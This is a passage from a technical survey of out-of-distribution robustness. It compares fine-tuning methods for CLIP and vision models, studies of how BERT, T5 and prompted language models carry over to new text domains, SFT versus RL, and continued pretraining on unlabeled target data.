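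Adapters did worse than full fine-tuning, so training few weights does not guarantee OOD accuracy. The differences among the last three rows are too small to rank them. Pan and colleagues took the results for adapters, LoRA and PEGO from another paper, and for their own method they used the number of blocks that gave the best accuracy on each dataset. The comparison with full fine-tuning is more reliable. With eight blocks on all five of DomainBed's non-digit datasets, their method averaged 76.4%, compared with 72.2% for full fine-tuning, and was more accurate on every dataset.

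Surgical fine-tuning also freezes most of the network. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained a model on the source data, then fine-tuned one part of it on a small labeled sample from the target domain. The resulting accuracy isn't OOD accuracy, because the model has trained on the target domain. These are their results for a CLIP ViT-B/16.

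| Layers updated on target data | Camelyon17 | FMoW |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 35.5% |
| All | 92.3% | 38.9% |
| Embedding layer (the first) | 95.6% | 36.0% |
| First three blocks | 92.5% | 39.8% |
| Last three blocks | 87.5% | 44.9% |
| Last layer | 90.1% | 36.9% |

Lee and colleagues explain the pattern by which layers handle each kind of change. Hospitals differ in lighting and color, which a network can correct in its first layer, while regions of the world differ in the shape and spacing of buildings, which later layers represent. In other tests, tuning the first block worked best for corrupted images, and tuning the last layer worked best for misleading cues such as gender in CelebA. Picking the best layers after seeing the results overstates the gain, and the gaps were smaller with the AdamW optimizer. Two automatic rules for choosing layers didn't beat choosing by hand.

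### Keeping the pretraining loss

Ordinary fine-tuning adds a classification head to CLIP and trains the model with cross-entropy. In *Finetune like you pretrain*, Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022) omit the head and train both of CLIP's encoders with its original contrastive loss. They pair each labeled image in a batch with a caption made from its class name. The fine-tuned model classifies images exactly as zero-shot CLIP does.

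Fine-tuning a CLIP ViT-B/16 with the contrastive loss beat full fine-tuning with cross-entropy by an average of 4.2 points OOD and 1.8 points ID over seven shifts (iWildCam, FMoW and the five ImageNet sets). It beat LP-FT by more than a point on both. Each method's learning rate and weight decay were tuned and chosen by ID accuracy. When every method's weights were averaged with the zero-shot model's, the contrastive loss kept its advantage, beating LP-FT by 1.3 points OOD. With a larger CLIP model, it also beat the best published result on iWildCam, which came from averaging more than 70 fine-tuned models, by 2.7 points on new cameras.

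It is not clear why this works. Training the text encoder with cross-entropy didn't give the same gain, and neither did building the head from the class names. The contrastive loss also has an apparent flaw. If a batch contains two fox images with the same caption, the model can at best give each copy of the caption a probability of one half, so the loss for each image cannot fall below ln 2, or about 0.69. But when Goyal and colleagues corrected for such repeats, accuracy went down.

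Captions can also describe the animal or object, which changes what the model gains from fine-tuning. In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026) fine-tuned six CLIP-type models on ImageNet with different captions. They then measured how often each model matched an image to its class name, and how often to a description that left the name out.

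| Fine-tuning captions | By name | By description |
|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 79.7% | 29.9% |
| Names only | 85.8% | 32.2% |
| Names and descriptions together | 85.8% | 28.1% |
| Names and descriptions handled separately, names often dropped | 84.7% | 44.6% |

Fine-tuning on names with descriptions added left the models slightly worse at using descriptions than before, presumably because the name alone was enough to match the image. The figures are medians on ImageNet's validation images. The gains were much smaller and less consistent on collections of birds and butterflies that were not in the fine-tuning data.

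### Changing the training images

Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning*, try to stop the model from learning that, say, a butterfly species goes with flowers. For each training photograph, they find the patches that contribute most to the label, which are mostly on the object, and replace them with patches from another photograph. The altered picture has no reliable label, so they don't train on one. Instead, they require the model's features for it to match those of the frozen pretrained model:

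loss = cross-entropy on the original image + 30 × mean squared difference in features on the altered image.

A model that has begun to recognize the butterfly by the flowers would still respond to them in the altered picture. The pretrained model should respond to them less, so the second term penalizes reliance on the flowers. The results for a CLIP ViT-B/32 can test this explanation.

| Fine-tuning | ImageNet | Average of five shifts |
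|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 44.2% |
| Feature matching on unaltered images | 76.9% | 51.3% |
| With random patches replaced | 77.6% | 52.7% |
| With the background replaced | 77.2% | 52.6% |
| With the object replaced | 77.5% | 53.1% |
| WiSE-FT, a = 0.5 | 76.6% | 52.4% |

Matching the pretrained features on ordinary photographs, an idea close to MIRO's, accounts for 7.1 points of the 8.9-point gain under shift. Replacing random patches adds 1.4 points, and targeting the object adds another 0.4. The explanation based on misleading cues may be right, but it accounts for little of the improvement. The method beat WiSE-FT by 0.3 points with a ViT-B/16. All of these tests use ImageNet variants, so the method's value on camera-trap images or tissue slides is unknown.

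### Choosing the optimizer

The optimizer turns gradients into changes to the weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. AdamW also divides each change by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, so a layer with gradients ten times as large changes about as much as the other layers.

*How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD* (Kumar, Shen and colleagues, 2022) compared SGD and AdamW on seven pretrained models and five datasets. It tried six learning rates for each optimizer and chose among them by in-distribution accuracy.

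| Optimizer | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|
| SGD | 72.0% |
| AdamW | 76.0% |
| SGD, first layer frozen | 76.7% |
| SGD without momentum, first layer frozen | 76.9% |
| AdamW, first layer frozen | 76.5% |

AdamW beat SGD by 4.0 points out of domain but only 1.2 in domain, and for a CLIP ViT-B/16 it won by 8.1 and 2.1 points. The two did equally well on an older ResNet-101. In the newer models, the first layer had much larger gradients than the rest, so SGD changed it too much. Freezing that layer, which holds less than 1% of the weights, brought SGD level with AdamW but helped AdamW little. This is good evidence that SGD did worse because it changed the first layer too much. Freezing the layer also reduces memory use.

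The large gradients seem to come from how the model was pretrained. When Kumar, Shen and colleagues pretrained the same ResNet with SGD and with AdamW, only the AdamW version had large gradients, and only that version lost OOD accuracy when fine-tuned with SGD.

Lee and colleagues got their best result on Camelyon17 by training only the first layer. This doesn't contradict the advice to freeze that layer, because they trained it on images from the new hospital, which let it adapt to that hospital's colors. Training on images from the old hospitals can only fit the layer more closely to those hospitals' colors.

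### Choosing settings with and without target data

Without target data, people usually have to choose settings by ID accuracy, which may not reveal large differences under shift, as with the two learning rates in Wortsman and colleagues' study. Choosing by ID accuracy can also lead to a model that has trained for too long. When Onda and colleagues fine-tuned a model on one set of bird species, its ability to match descriptions to unfamiliar species peaked at around pass 20, but selecting by accuracy on the familiar species led to the model from pass 60. The timing of the peak varied with the method and the dataset, so there is no fixed earlier point at which to stop.

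If several models have ID accuracies within sampling error of one another, it is sensible to choose the one that differs least from the pretrained model. This extends the cautious rule for choosing the mixing weight a in WiSE-FT, but it is a guess for other methods. The ecologists' photographs come from several cameras, so they can do better by choosing settings based on accuracy on held-out cameras, as DomainBed's rules allow.

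A fair comparison in this setting gives every method the same validation images and the same number of attempts. Goyal et al. and Kumar, Shen et al. come close to this. TPGM also uses only ID validation images, but it fits a separate limit for each layer to them, so it draws more information from them than a method that uses them to pick one learning rate.

Some methods adapt the model to unlabeled test images as they arrive. *To Adapt or Not to Adapt?* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines a method that adjusts CLIP's captions for each image until its predictions on altered copies of the image become more confident. On datasets such as ImageNet, fewer than 10% of these adjustments corrected a wrong answer, and some made a right answer wrong. By adapting only when CLIP's predictions for the copies disagreed, Jiang and colleagues skipped about 85% of the adjustments without losing accuracy.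 Adapting all the weights is riskier. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests on corrupted ImageNet images, continuously updating the whole network reduced accuracy from 46.5% to 1.8%, while updating only the first block raised it to 49.0%.

A small labeled target sample is much more informative for choosing between models. With 500 images and accuracy near 80%, each model's score is uncertain by about 3.5 points either way, but comparing two models on the same images is more precise. If only the first model is right on 40 images and only the second is right on 20, their accuracy differs by 20/500, or 4 points, with a standard error of about √60/500, or 1.5 points. The same images could instead be used for training, as in surgical fine-tuning, but then any method compared with it should also train on them. The final test needs target images that were not used for selection or training.

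Using another shifted dataset to choose fine-tuning settings helps only if its shift resembles the one the model will face. Someone who used Camelyon17 to decide which layers to update would choose the embedding layer. On FMoW, updating that layer added 0.5 points, while updating the last three blocks added 9.4. In a published comparison, every method should be allowed to use the extra dataset, and results on that dataset should be left out of the OOD average. For instance, if a method is tuned on ImageNet-Sketch, only the other four of the five usual ImageNet shifts can be used to test it.

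## How well do pretrained language models carry over to new text domains and tasks?

Most of the results so far come from images. A language model can be tested on a new domain or a new task. A model fine-tuned on clothing reviews and tested on music reviews faces a new domain but the same task, because it still has to judge whether a review is favorable. If the same model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the task is new. A change of format falls somewhere in between, as when a model that has learned to mark the answer in a passage must write it in its own words. Unlike an image classifier with a fixed list of classes, a language model can attempt a new task, because it can read a description of the task and answer in text.

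It is hard to establish that a text domain or task is new to a pretrained language model. Like zero-shot CLIP, a language model used only through prompting has no fine-tuning set, so whether a test is new depends on the pretraining data. Web-scale text very likely includes product reviews of every kind. It also includes quizzes with answers, exam papers and translations, so pretraining may have unintentionally taught the model the task. The test set itself may be online with its labels, and a search for exact copies misses paraphrases. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* that the only confirmed shift for large language models is one of time, which requires test data released after the pretraining data were collected.

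### BERT and the models it replaced

*Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared pretrained transformers with older models on seven datasets. The older models included LSTMs, which read a text word by word and start from word vectors such as word2vec or GloVe. The transformers included BERT and RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained on about ten times as much text.

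Each cell below gives the ID score followed by the OOD score. SST-2 contains short film reviews by critics, and IMDb contains long ones by the public. In the third row, models answer questions about news articles. In the last row, they rate how similar two sentences are, and the score is the correlation with people's ratings, multiplied by 100. The older model is an LSTM with word2vec, except in the third row, where it is a reading-comprehension network.

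| Training data, then test data | Older model | BERT Base | BERT Large | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, IMDb | 87.5 / 78.0 | 91.9 / 87.5 | 93.6 / 88.3 | 95.6 / 92.8 |
| IMDb, SST-2 | 89.9 / 63.7 | 91.8 / 87.6 | 92.9 / 88.6 | 94.3 / 91.0 |
| CNN, Daily Mail | 39.0 / 29.7 | 53.2 / 46.7 | 67.2 / 59.8 | 71.5 / 72.2 |
| Headlines, other news sentences | 66.2 / −1.9 | 87.0 / 69.9 | 88.3 / 63.6 | 91.3 / 75.5 |

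Higher accuracy in general doesn't fully explain the transformers' advantage. An LSTM with GloVe vectors nearly matched BERT Base on IMDb (91.3% against 91.8%) but fell further behind on SST-2 (79.9% against 87.6%). The amount of training text can't fully explain the advantage either, because GloVe's vectors were trained on about 840 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and BERT on about three billion.

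Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that larger BERT models do not reduce the gap between ID and OOD scores. The table supports this, but BERT Large (340 million weights) still had a higher OOD score than BERT Base (110 million) in three of the four rows, including by 13.1 points on the Daily Mail. In the last row, its OOD score was 6.3 points lower. RoBERTa did best throughout. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute this to its larger and more varied pretraining data, though they did not test this separately.

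Some of the shifts were very small. After fine-tuning on reviews of American restaurants, BERT Base scored 90.8% on reviews of American restaurants and between 91.0% and 92.0% on reviews of Chinese, Italian and Japanese restaurants. The shift from reviews of baby clothes to reviews of music was much harder.

### Question answering on other kinds of text

SQuAD is a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and each answer is a span of text from the passage. The usual score, F1, measures how much the model's words overlap with the correct ones. If the correct answer is "Robert F. Kennedy" and the model answers "Kennedy", precision is 1 (every word it gave is correct) and recall is ⅓ (it gave one of the three correct words), so F1 is 2 × 1 × ⅓ / (1 + ⅓) = 0.5.

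In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) built new test sets by following SQuAD's procedure with passages from other sources, so that little besides the text changed. More than 100 models lost an average of 3.8 F1 points on New York Times articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. The researchers also answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, and their scores fell by only 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points, so the new questions were not much harder for people.

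BERT Large scored 92.7 on Wikipedia and 80.8 on Amazon reviews, while BiDAF, an earlier network, scored 77.2 and 56.2. BERT's drop is nine points smaller, but this is about what its higher score on Wikipedia would lead us to expect, so it doesn't by itself show that BERT is more robust. A line on the probit scale through BiDAF and a stronger version of it, which already used some pretrained word features, predicts 81.5 for BERT Large on Amazon reviews. Image classifiers show much the same pattern on ImageNet-V2.

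Training on five more question-answering datasets put one model, Delphi, well above the line on Reddit and Amazon. Many other models with additional training data stayed near it.

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to over 350 models, with 11 million to 175 billion weights, and 15 shifted datasets. Fully fine-tuned models of different architectures followed the same trend. Among fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 models, size did not correlate strongly with effective robustness. Updating only a few weights, as LoRA does, made no noticeable difference, and neither did two training methods designed for robustness.

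Models without fine-tuning were well above the trend. Some were zero-shot, and others used in-context learning, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples and the weights don't change. However, the best fine-tuned model scored over ten points higher on SQuAD than the best in-context model and about the same on the other datasets, so the in-context model's higher effective robustness did not make it more accurate on unfamiliar text.

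As Awadalla and colleagues increased the number of fine-tuning examples from 16 to 1,024, GPT models improved on SQuAD but gradually lost their effective robustness, as image networks do. This robustness also depended on the test. Among models without fine-tuning, only the two largest kept it on SearchQA, which pairs quiz-show questions with search results.

### Harder shifts and prompted models

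By 2023, many of the usual tests were too easy to be informative. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned T5-large, a medium-sized language model from Google, on Amazon reviews. It scored 90.9% on new Amazon reviews, 92.7% on IMDb and 89.3% on Yelp, but only 49.9% on tweets and 47.4% on DynaSent, which includes sentences people wrote to fool a model. For their benchmark, BOSS, they kept the tests with large drops in score. BOSS covers five tasks, each with one training dataset and three OOD test datasets. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) also found mixed results across 19 fine-tuned models, with 14 successes on OOD tests and many remaining failures.

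Yuan and colleagues tested five methods for improving robustness on BOSS. None was consistently better than ordinary fine-tuning, and only one, which trains on slightly perturbed inputs, helped on more than half of the datasets. Most domain generalization methods have had similar results on images.

The study also compared fine-tuned models with larger models that were only prompted. The table gives each model's ID score, followed by the average of its three OOD scores. The small model is DeBERTa for named entity recognition and T5 for the other tasks. T5-3B has three billion parameters, and text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, received examples from the ID dataset in its prompt.

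| Task | Small model, fine-tuned | T5-3B, fine-tuned | text-davinci-003, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging sentiment | 90.9 / 57.5 | 90.6 / 58.7 | 84.6 / 73.7 |
| Deciding whether a sentence follows | 89.4 / 45.5 | 90.6 / 51.9 | 71.2 / 53.2 |
| Finding names | 79.9 / 54.2 | 46.8 / 46.6 | 48.6 / 48.5 |
| Answering questions | 93.1 / 50.8 | 94.4 / 52.9 | 82.3 / 60.6 |

(The fifth task, detecting toxic comments, also favored the prompted model under shift, although the paper lists two different sets of scores for the small model.)

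Yuan and colleagues recommend fine-tuning for familiar data and prompting a large model for unfamiliar data. The evidence for prompting on unfamiliar data is weaker than it looks. They chose the unfamiliar datasets partly because a fine-tuned T5 failed on them, which puts the fine-tuned models at a disadvantage. In question answering, the prompted model's lead comes entirely from SearchQA, where it scored 69.6 against 37.5 for the fine-tuned model. On news articles, it was nine points behind.

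Model size and adaptation method also changed together. T5-3B shows how much size can matter when both models are fine-tuned, since it closed 6.4 points of the 7.7-point gap between the small model and text-davinci-003 on the second task. The examples in the prompt added only 2.3 points to text-davinci-003's OOD average for sentiment, so it had most of its lead there without them. Some of that lead may also be due to contamination, since all these datasets were public. A current model would probably score higher, but its developers have had years to collect these datasets, so a higher score would be weaker evidence of how well it handles unseen text.

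### Rare counterexamples in the training data

Models that decide whether one sentence follows from another are usually trained on MNLI. As their ID accuracy on MNLI improved, their OOD accuracy on one adversarial test first fell and then rose. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models first learned to rely on a misleading cue, such as the number of words the two sentences share.

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) studied word overlap as a cue in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. In MNLI, when two sentences share many words, one usually follows from the other. In the HANS test set, shared words don't predict whether it does. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" does not imply "The manager saw the tourists". BERT Base trained on MNLI without pretraining scored 49.9% on HANS, about chance. With pretraining,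 BERT Base scored 62.5%, BERT Large 71.4% and RoBERTa Large 77.1%.

MNLI's 393,000 training pairs include 727 in which every word of the second sentence appears in the first and yet the second does not follow. Tu and colleagues removed pairs whose second sentence does not follow from the first, starting with those that shared the most words. After they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most pretrained models were near chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random pairs did not lower their accuracy. Pretraining therefore helped the models learn from rare examples, but did not by itself teach them to ignore word overlap.

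A pretrained model can partly overcome a bias in its fine-tuning data if the data contain enough exceptions, which qualifies the rule of thumb that pretraining helps with new kinds of input but not with biased fine-tuning data. How many exceptions are enough depends on how hard they are. PAWS tests whether models can tell if two questions mean the same thing when they contain the same words in a different order. The corresponding training set has 247 such exceptions among 364,000 pairs, and pretraining barely helped. The pretrained models scored between 36.1% and 42.6% on PAWS, and BERT without pretraining scored 40.6%. When Tu and colleagues trained directly on examples from each test, the models quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS with almost 12,000 examples. PAWS sentences are over twice as long as those in HANS and have more complicated grammar.

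Rare examples also take longer to learn. BERT Base's accuracy on MNLI stopped improving after about three passes through the data, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Image models tend to lose robustness when fine-tuned for too long, so using in-distribution accuracy to decide when to stop can end training too early or too late.

### Prompting, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

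People can adapt a current language model by putting examples in the prompt or changing its weights. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes the weights by training the model to reproduce given answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

Lampinen and colleagues (2025) compared prompting with fine-tuning in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They gave models the same information in either form, using invented facts that the models could not have learned in pretraining. Models drew several kinds of inference more flexibly from facts in the prompt than from facts learned through fine-tuning. One kind is reversal, such as naming Orla's child after learning that Orla is Finn's mother. Fine-tuned models could make some reversals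 when the facts belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge. Adding inferences worked out in context to the fine-tuning data also narrowed the difference. The experiment tested new uses of known facts rather than a new kind of text. In practice, prompting only works if the information fits in the prompt every time.

Chu and colleagues (2025) compared SFT with RL in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, using an arithmetic card game called GeneralPoints and a task of finding a route through city streets. They trained models under one set of rules and tested them under another, in which a jack might be worth 11 instead of 10, for example. Models trained with RL generalized to the new rules and to visual changes in the images, whereas those trained with SFT tended to memorize the training rules.

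Chu and colleagues ran RL on models that had already been through SFT, so their experiment compares the two methods less cleanly than the title suggests. They found that SFT was still necessary to make the output format stable. Without a stable format, a scoring program may fail to find a correct answer in the text and so can't reward it. The result therefore favors SFT followed by RL over SFT alone.

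RL's advantage over SFT in generalization may also depend on the data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) looks for an explanation in the training examples of vision-language models, and proposes filtering the SFT data to close the gap. RL might need less filtering because many RL methods compare each attempt at a problem with the average of several attempts. If the model always succeeds or always fails, all the attempts score the same and the problem has no effect on the weights. SFT trains on every example, regardless of difficulty. The paper also cites earlier work in which small models reasoned better after SFT on a stronger model's answers than after RL, so RL is not always better.

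A different explanation looks at how much training changes the model's answers. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) relate the loss of earlier abilities to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's output distributions before and after fine-tuning. For two distributions p and q over the same outcomes, it is

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

Suppose a model answers a question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and after fine-tuning it answers "yes" 90% of the time. If p is the new distribution and q is the old one, the KL divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. It would be 0 if the distribution had not changed. Swapping p and q gives 0.51, so the order matters.

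Shenfeld and colleagues argue that RL tends to find solutions with a small divergence from the original model, even when its objective doesn't penalize divergence. For example, a model might solve a problem by method A 70% of the time, solve it by method B 20% of the time, and get it wrong the other 10%. RL that rewards any correct answer could remove the mistakes and keep the ratio of A to B, which gives a divergence of ln(1/0.9), or 0.11. SFT on solutions that all use method B would also remove the mistakes, but it would make the model use B every time, which gives a divergence of ln(1/0.2), or 1.61.

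By this account, forgetting depends on the distribution that training leads to, and RL is only one way to reach a distribution close to the original model's. SFT on answers similar to what the model would have written should also cause little forgetting. However, a model can keep its old abilities and still do poorly on a new domain.

### Fine-tuning on one group of users

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, tested how SFT handles changes in user prompts, which every chatbot faces. They used WildChat, a collection of a million prompts that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They fine-tuned three base models with 7 to 14 billion weights on prompts and answers from one period, group of users or place, and tested them on prompts from another. They compared each model with the same base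 model fine-tuned on prompts from the test period, group or place, using GPT-4o to judge which model's answers were better.

Models trained on earlier prompts lost 44% of the comparisons and won 37%. Across user groups they lost 87% and won 2%, and across places they lost 88% and won 1%. The 14-billion-parameter model did no better against its opponent than the 7-billion-parameter model did. Seegmiller and Preum report a "73% average loss", which refers to the share of comparisons lost, not a fall in accuracy.

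The time test was milder by design, because the opponent trained on all the prompts up to the test period and shared much of its data with the model. The results for user groups are harder to explain, because the loss rate was twice as high as in the time test even though prompts differed slightly less between user groups than between periods. On MAUVE, the study's main measure, the scores were 0.61 between groups and 0.54 between periods, where a lower score means a larger shift.

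Repeated prompts may be part of the reason. Seegmiller and Preum noticed that heavy users often send variations on one template. They kept the test prompts out of the opponent's training data, but the opponent could still have trained on near-copies from the same person. Holding out all of a user's prompts would show how much this matters. Language may add to the differences between places. The study was meant to use only English prompts, but one of its sample prompts from Paris is in French.

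### Can pretraining go on too long?

RoBERTa's results suggest that more pretraining text is better, but in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that longer pretraining sometimes gave a worse model after fine-tuning. They call this catastrophic overtraining and report it for models of several sizes and architectures.

Their explanation is that long pretraining makes a model more fragile, so the same change to its weights does more damage. In a simplified version, fine-tuning that moves the weights a distance d raises the model's loss on its earlier abilities by ½hd², where h measures the model's sensitivity to such changes. The figures below are invented.

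| Pretraining | Loss before fine-tuning | Sensitivity h | Loss after a move of 0.2 | Loss after a move of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 2.50 | 1 | 2.52 | 2.63 |
| Longer | 2.45 | 2 | 2.49 | 2.70 |

The model with longer pretraining starts out better and stays better after a small change to its weights, but after a larger change it becomes the worse of the two. Gentle fine-tuning would avoid the problem in this example, but it may not be enough if the new task is very different from pretraining, because the weights then have to change a lot. Springer and colleagues' theoretical analysis implies that the harm may be inevitable in such cases, even with a penalty on changes to the weights. They suggest that WiSE-FT might help.

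They do not establish how much the effect depends on the optimizer, the pretraining data and the objective. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) examines the role of the learning rate. Until the causes are clearer, a developer who has saved several checkpoints from a pretraining run can fine-tune more than one and compare the results, instead of assuming the last is the best starting point.

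## Does further pretraining on unlabeled target data help?

Unlabeled data from a new domain are often easy to get. The ecologists may have thousands of photographs from new camera sites in which nobody has identified the animals, and hospitals accumulate unlabeled slides in their normal work. Continued pretraining uses such data in an extra stage before fine-tuning:

1. Take a pretrained model.
2. Train it further on unlabeled target data with a self-supervised objective, such as predicting masked words or matching views of an image.
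3. Fine-tune it on labeled source data.
4. Test it on new examples from the target domain.

The test still measures OOD accuracy, because the fine-tuning data include nothing from the target domain. If step 3 uses labeled target data, the test measures ID accuracy. A gain then means that the extra stage helped the model learn the task within one domain, not that it helped the model apply what it learned from labels in one domain to another. Many of the results for language models come from tests that fine-tune on labeled target data.

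### Modern labels for old English

In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Contextualized Embeddings for Sequence Labeling*, Han and Eisenstein (2019) tagged parts of speech in English from the 15th to 17th centuries (the target domain), using labels only from 20th-century English (the source domain). They first trained BERT to predict masked words in the old texts and a similar amount of modern text, then fine-tuned it on the modern labels.

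The extra stage raised accuracy on the old texts from 85.3% to 89.8% and left accuracy on modern text at 98.2%. Almost all of the gain came from words missing from the labeled modern text, such as those with old spellings. Accuracy rose from 71.1% to 86.8% on these words, but only from 90.4% to 90.8% on the others.

Fine-tuning on labeled old texts gave 98.8%, so a large gap remained. Part of the gap arose because annotators had labeled the two collections differently. The modern labels give "to" a single tag of its own, while the old ones distinguish the "to" in "to study" from the "to" in "to Italy", and the adapted model made 5,337 errors on this one word. A model can learn unfamiliar spellings from unlabeled text, but it can't learn the annotators' conventions that way.

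### Four domains and eight tasks

*Don't Stop Pretraining* (Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) tested two kinds of continued pretraining on RoBERTa. Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) uses a large collection of text from the task's field, such as 7.55 billion tokens of biomedical papers. Task-adaptive pretraining (TAPT) uses only the task's own training texts, without their labels, and goes through them 100 times. In both cases, the researchers then fine-tuned the model on labeled examples of the task, so these are ID results.

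Control models received further pretraining on an irrelevant domain, such as product reviews for a biomedical task. The scores below are F1 multiplied by 100.

| Domain | Task | No extra stage | Irrelevant domain | DAPT | TAPT | DAPT, then TAPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | Relations between chemicals and proteins | 81.9 | 79.4 | 84.2 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| Biomedicine | Roles of sentences in abstracts | 87.2 | 86.9 | 87.6 | 87.7 | 87.8 |
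| Computer science | Purposes of citations | 63.0 | 66.4 | 75.4 | 67.4 | 75.6 |
| Computer science | Relations between concepts | 77.3 | 79.2 | 80.8 | 79.3 | 81.3 |
| News | Partisanship | 86.6 | 76.4 | 88.2 | 90.4 | 90.0 |
| News | Topic | 93.9 | 93.5 | 93.9 | 94.5 | 94.6 |
| Reviews | Helpfulness | 65.1 | 65.1 | 66.5 | 68.5 | 68.7 |
| Reviews | Sentiment | 95.0 | 94.1 | 95.4 | 95.5 | 95.6 |

Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) raised the average score by 2.8 points, while pretraining on an irrelevant domain lowered it by 1.1, so the gain depended on relevant text, not just longer training. But more than half of the gain came from the citation task, which has only 139 test examples.

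TAPT beat DAPT on five of the eight tasks with far less text, but running it on one task's text can lower the score on another task in the same field. When Gururangan and colleagues ran TAPT on the abstracts and then fine-tuned on the chemical relations, the model scored 80.4, compared with 81.9 without further pretraining.

### How contrastive pretraining can connect domains

*Connect, Not Collapse* (Shen, Jones et al., 2022) argues that after contrastive pretraining, a classifier trained on labels from one domain can work in another, even when the pretrained features clearly distinguish the two. On this account, it isn't necessary to make the features of different domains look alike, as methods such as CORAL and DANN try to do.

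The example has two classes (clocks and butterflies) and two domains (sketches and photographs), with labels only for the sketches. Contrastive pretraining teaches a model to represent altered views of the same image similarly. A small crop can hide what an object is, and removing color can make a photograph look more like a sketch, so views of different images are sometimes identical. The connectivity of two kinds of image is the probability that they appear as two views of one original. The values below are invented.

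| Pair of images | Connectivity |
|---|---|
| Same class, same domain | ρ = 0.11 |
| Same class, different domain | α = 0.06 |
| Different class, same domain | β = 0.05 |
| Different class, different domain | γ = 0.03 |

For the version of the contrastive loss that Shen and colleagues analyze, the best features are those whose inner products come closest to a fixed multiple of these connectivities. Four kinds of image allow four independent patterns, and the connectivities determine the strength of each (its eigenvalue).

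| Pattern | Clock sketch | Butterfly sketch | Clock photo | Butterfly photo | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | + | + | + | + | ρ + α + β + γ = 0.25 |
| Class | + | − | + | − | ρ + α − β − γ = 0.09 |
| Domain | + | + | − | − | ρ + β − α − γ = 0.07 |
| Mixed | + | − | − | + | ρ + γ − α − β = 0.03 |

A network with room for three features keeps the three strongest patterns and drops the mixed one. A linear classifier trained on the sketches then relies on the class feature, since the other two have the same value for every sketch. The class feature has the same meaning for photographs, so the classifier classifies them correctly. The domain feature still separates sketches from photographs perfectly.

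Swapping α and γ makes a clock sketch more strongly connected to a butterfly photo than to a clock photo. The class pattern's strength falls to 0.03 and the mixed pattern's rises to 0.09, so the network drops the class pattern instead. A classifier trained on sketches then gets every photo wrong. The method works in this example if α and β are both larger than γ and smaller than ρ. Shen and colleagues prove a similar result for many classes.

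Contrastive pretraining on unlabeled images from both domains, followed by fine-tuning on labeled source images, gave an average target accuracy of 44.9% over 12 pairs of DomainNet styles, compared with 37.7% for ordinary training and 45.8% for DANN. A classifier that used the contrastive features to distinguish two domains had an error of 8%, compared with 14% when it used DANN's features.

They also tested whether the images that bridge two domains matter. When they pretrained only on images whose domain was easiest to recognize, target accuracy was 4 to 16 points lower than with random subsets of the same size. This experiment is better evidence for the explanation than the accuracy figures are, because it changes the connections between domains while keeping the amount of data fixed.

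None of these networks started from ImageNet or CLIP, so the experiments show how much unlabeled target images help when the starting point is weak. Kumar and colleagues got 79.7% accuracy on a 40-class version of DomainNet by linear probing a CLIP network. Shen and colleagues also used 40 classes but averaged over more source styles. Broad pretraining seems to have helped far more than pretraining on the two domains alone.

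### Mixed results on WILDS

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues added 14.5 million unlabeled examples to eight WILDS datasets in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021). They tested self-supervised pretraining on six of the datasets, using SwAV (a contrastive method) for images and masked-word prediction for text. The last column gives results for ordinary training with the extra data's true labels, where these were available.

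| Dataset and score | Origin of unlabeled data | Ordinary training | Extra pretraining | Labels for the extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, accuracy | Test hospital | 82.0 | 91.4 | – |
| FMoW, accuracy in the worst region | Test period | 34.8 | 36.3 | 58.7 |
| iWildCam, macro F1 | Other cameras | 32.2 | 29.0 | 44.0 |
| PovertyMap, correlation × 100 | Test countries | 49 | 45 | – |
| CivilComments, accuracy in the worst group | Other comments | 66.6 | 65.7 | 69.4 |
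| Amazon, accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer | Test reviewers | 54.2 | 53.9 | 56.4 |

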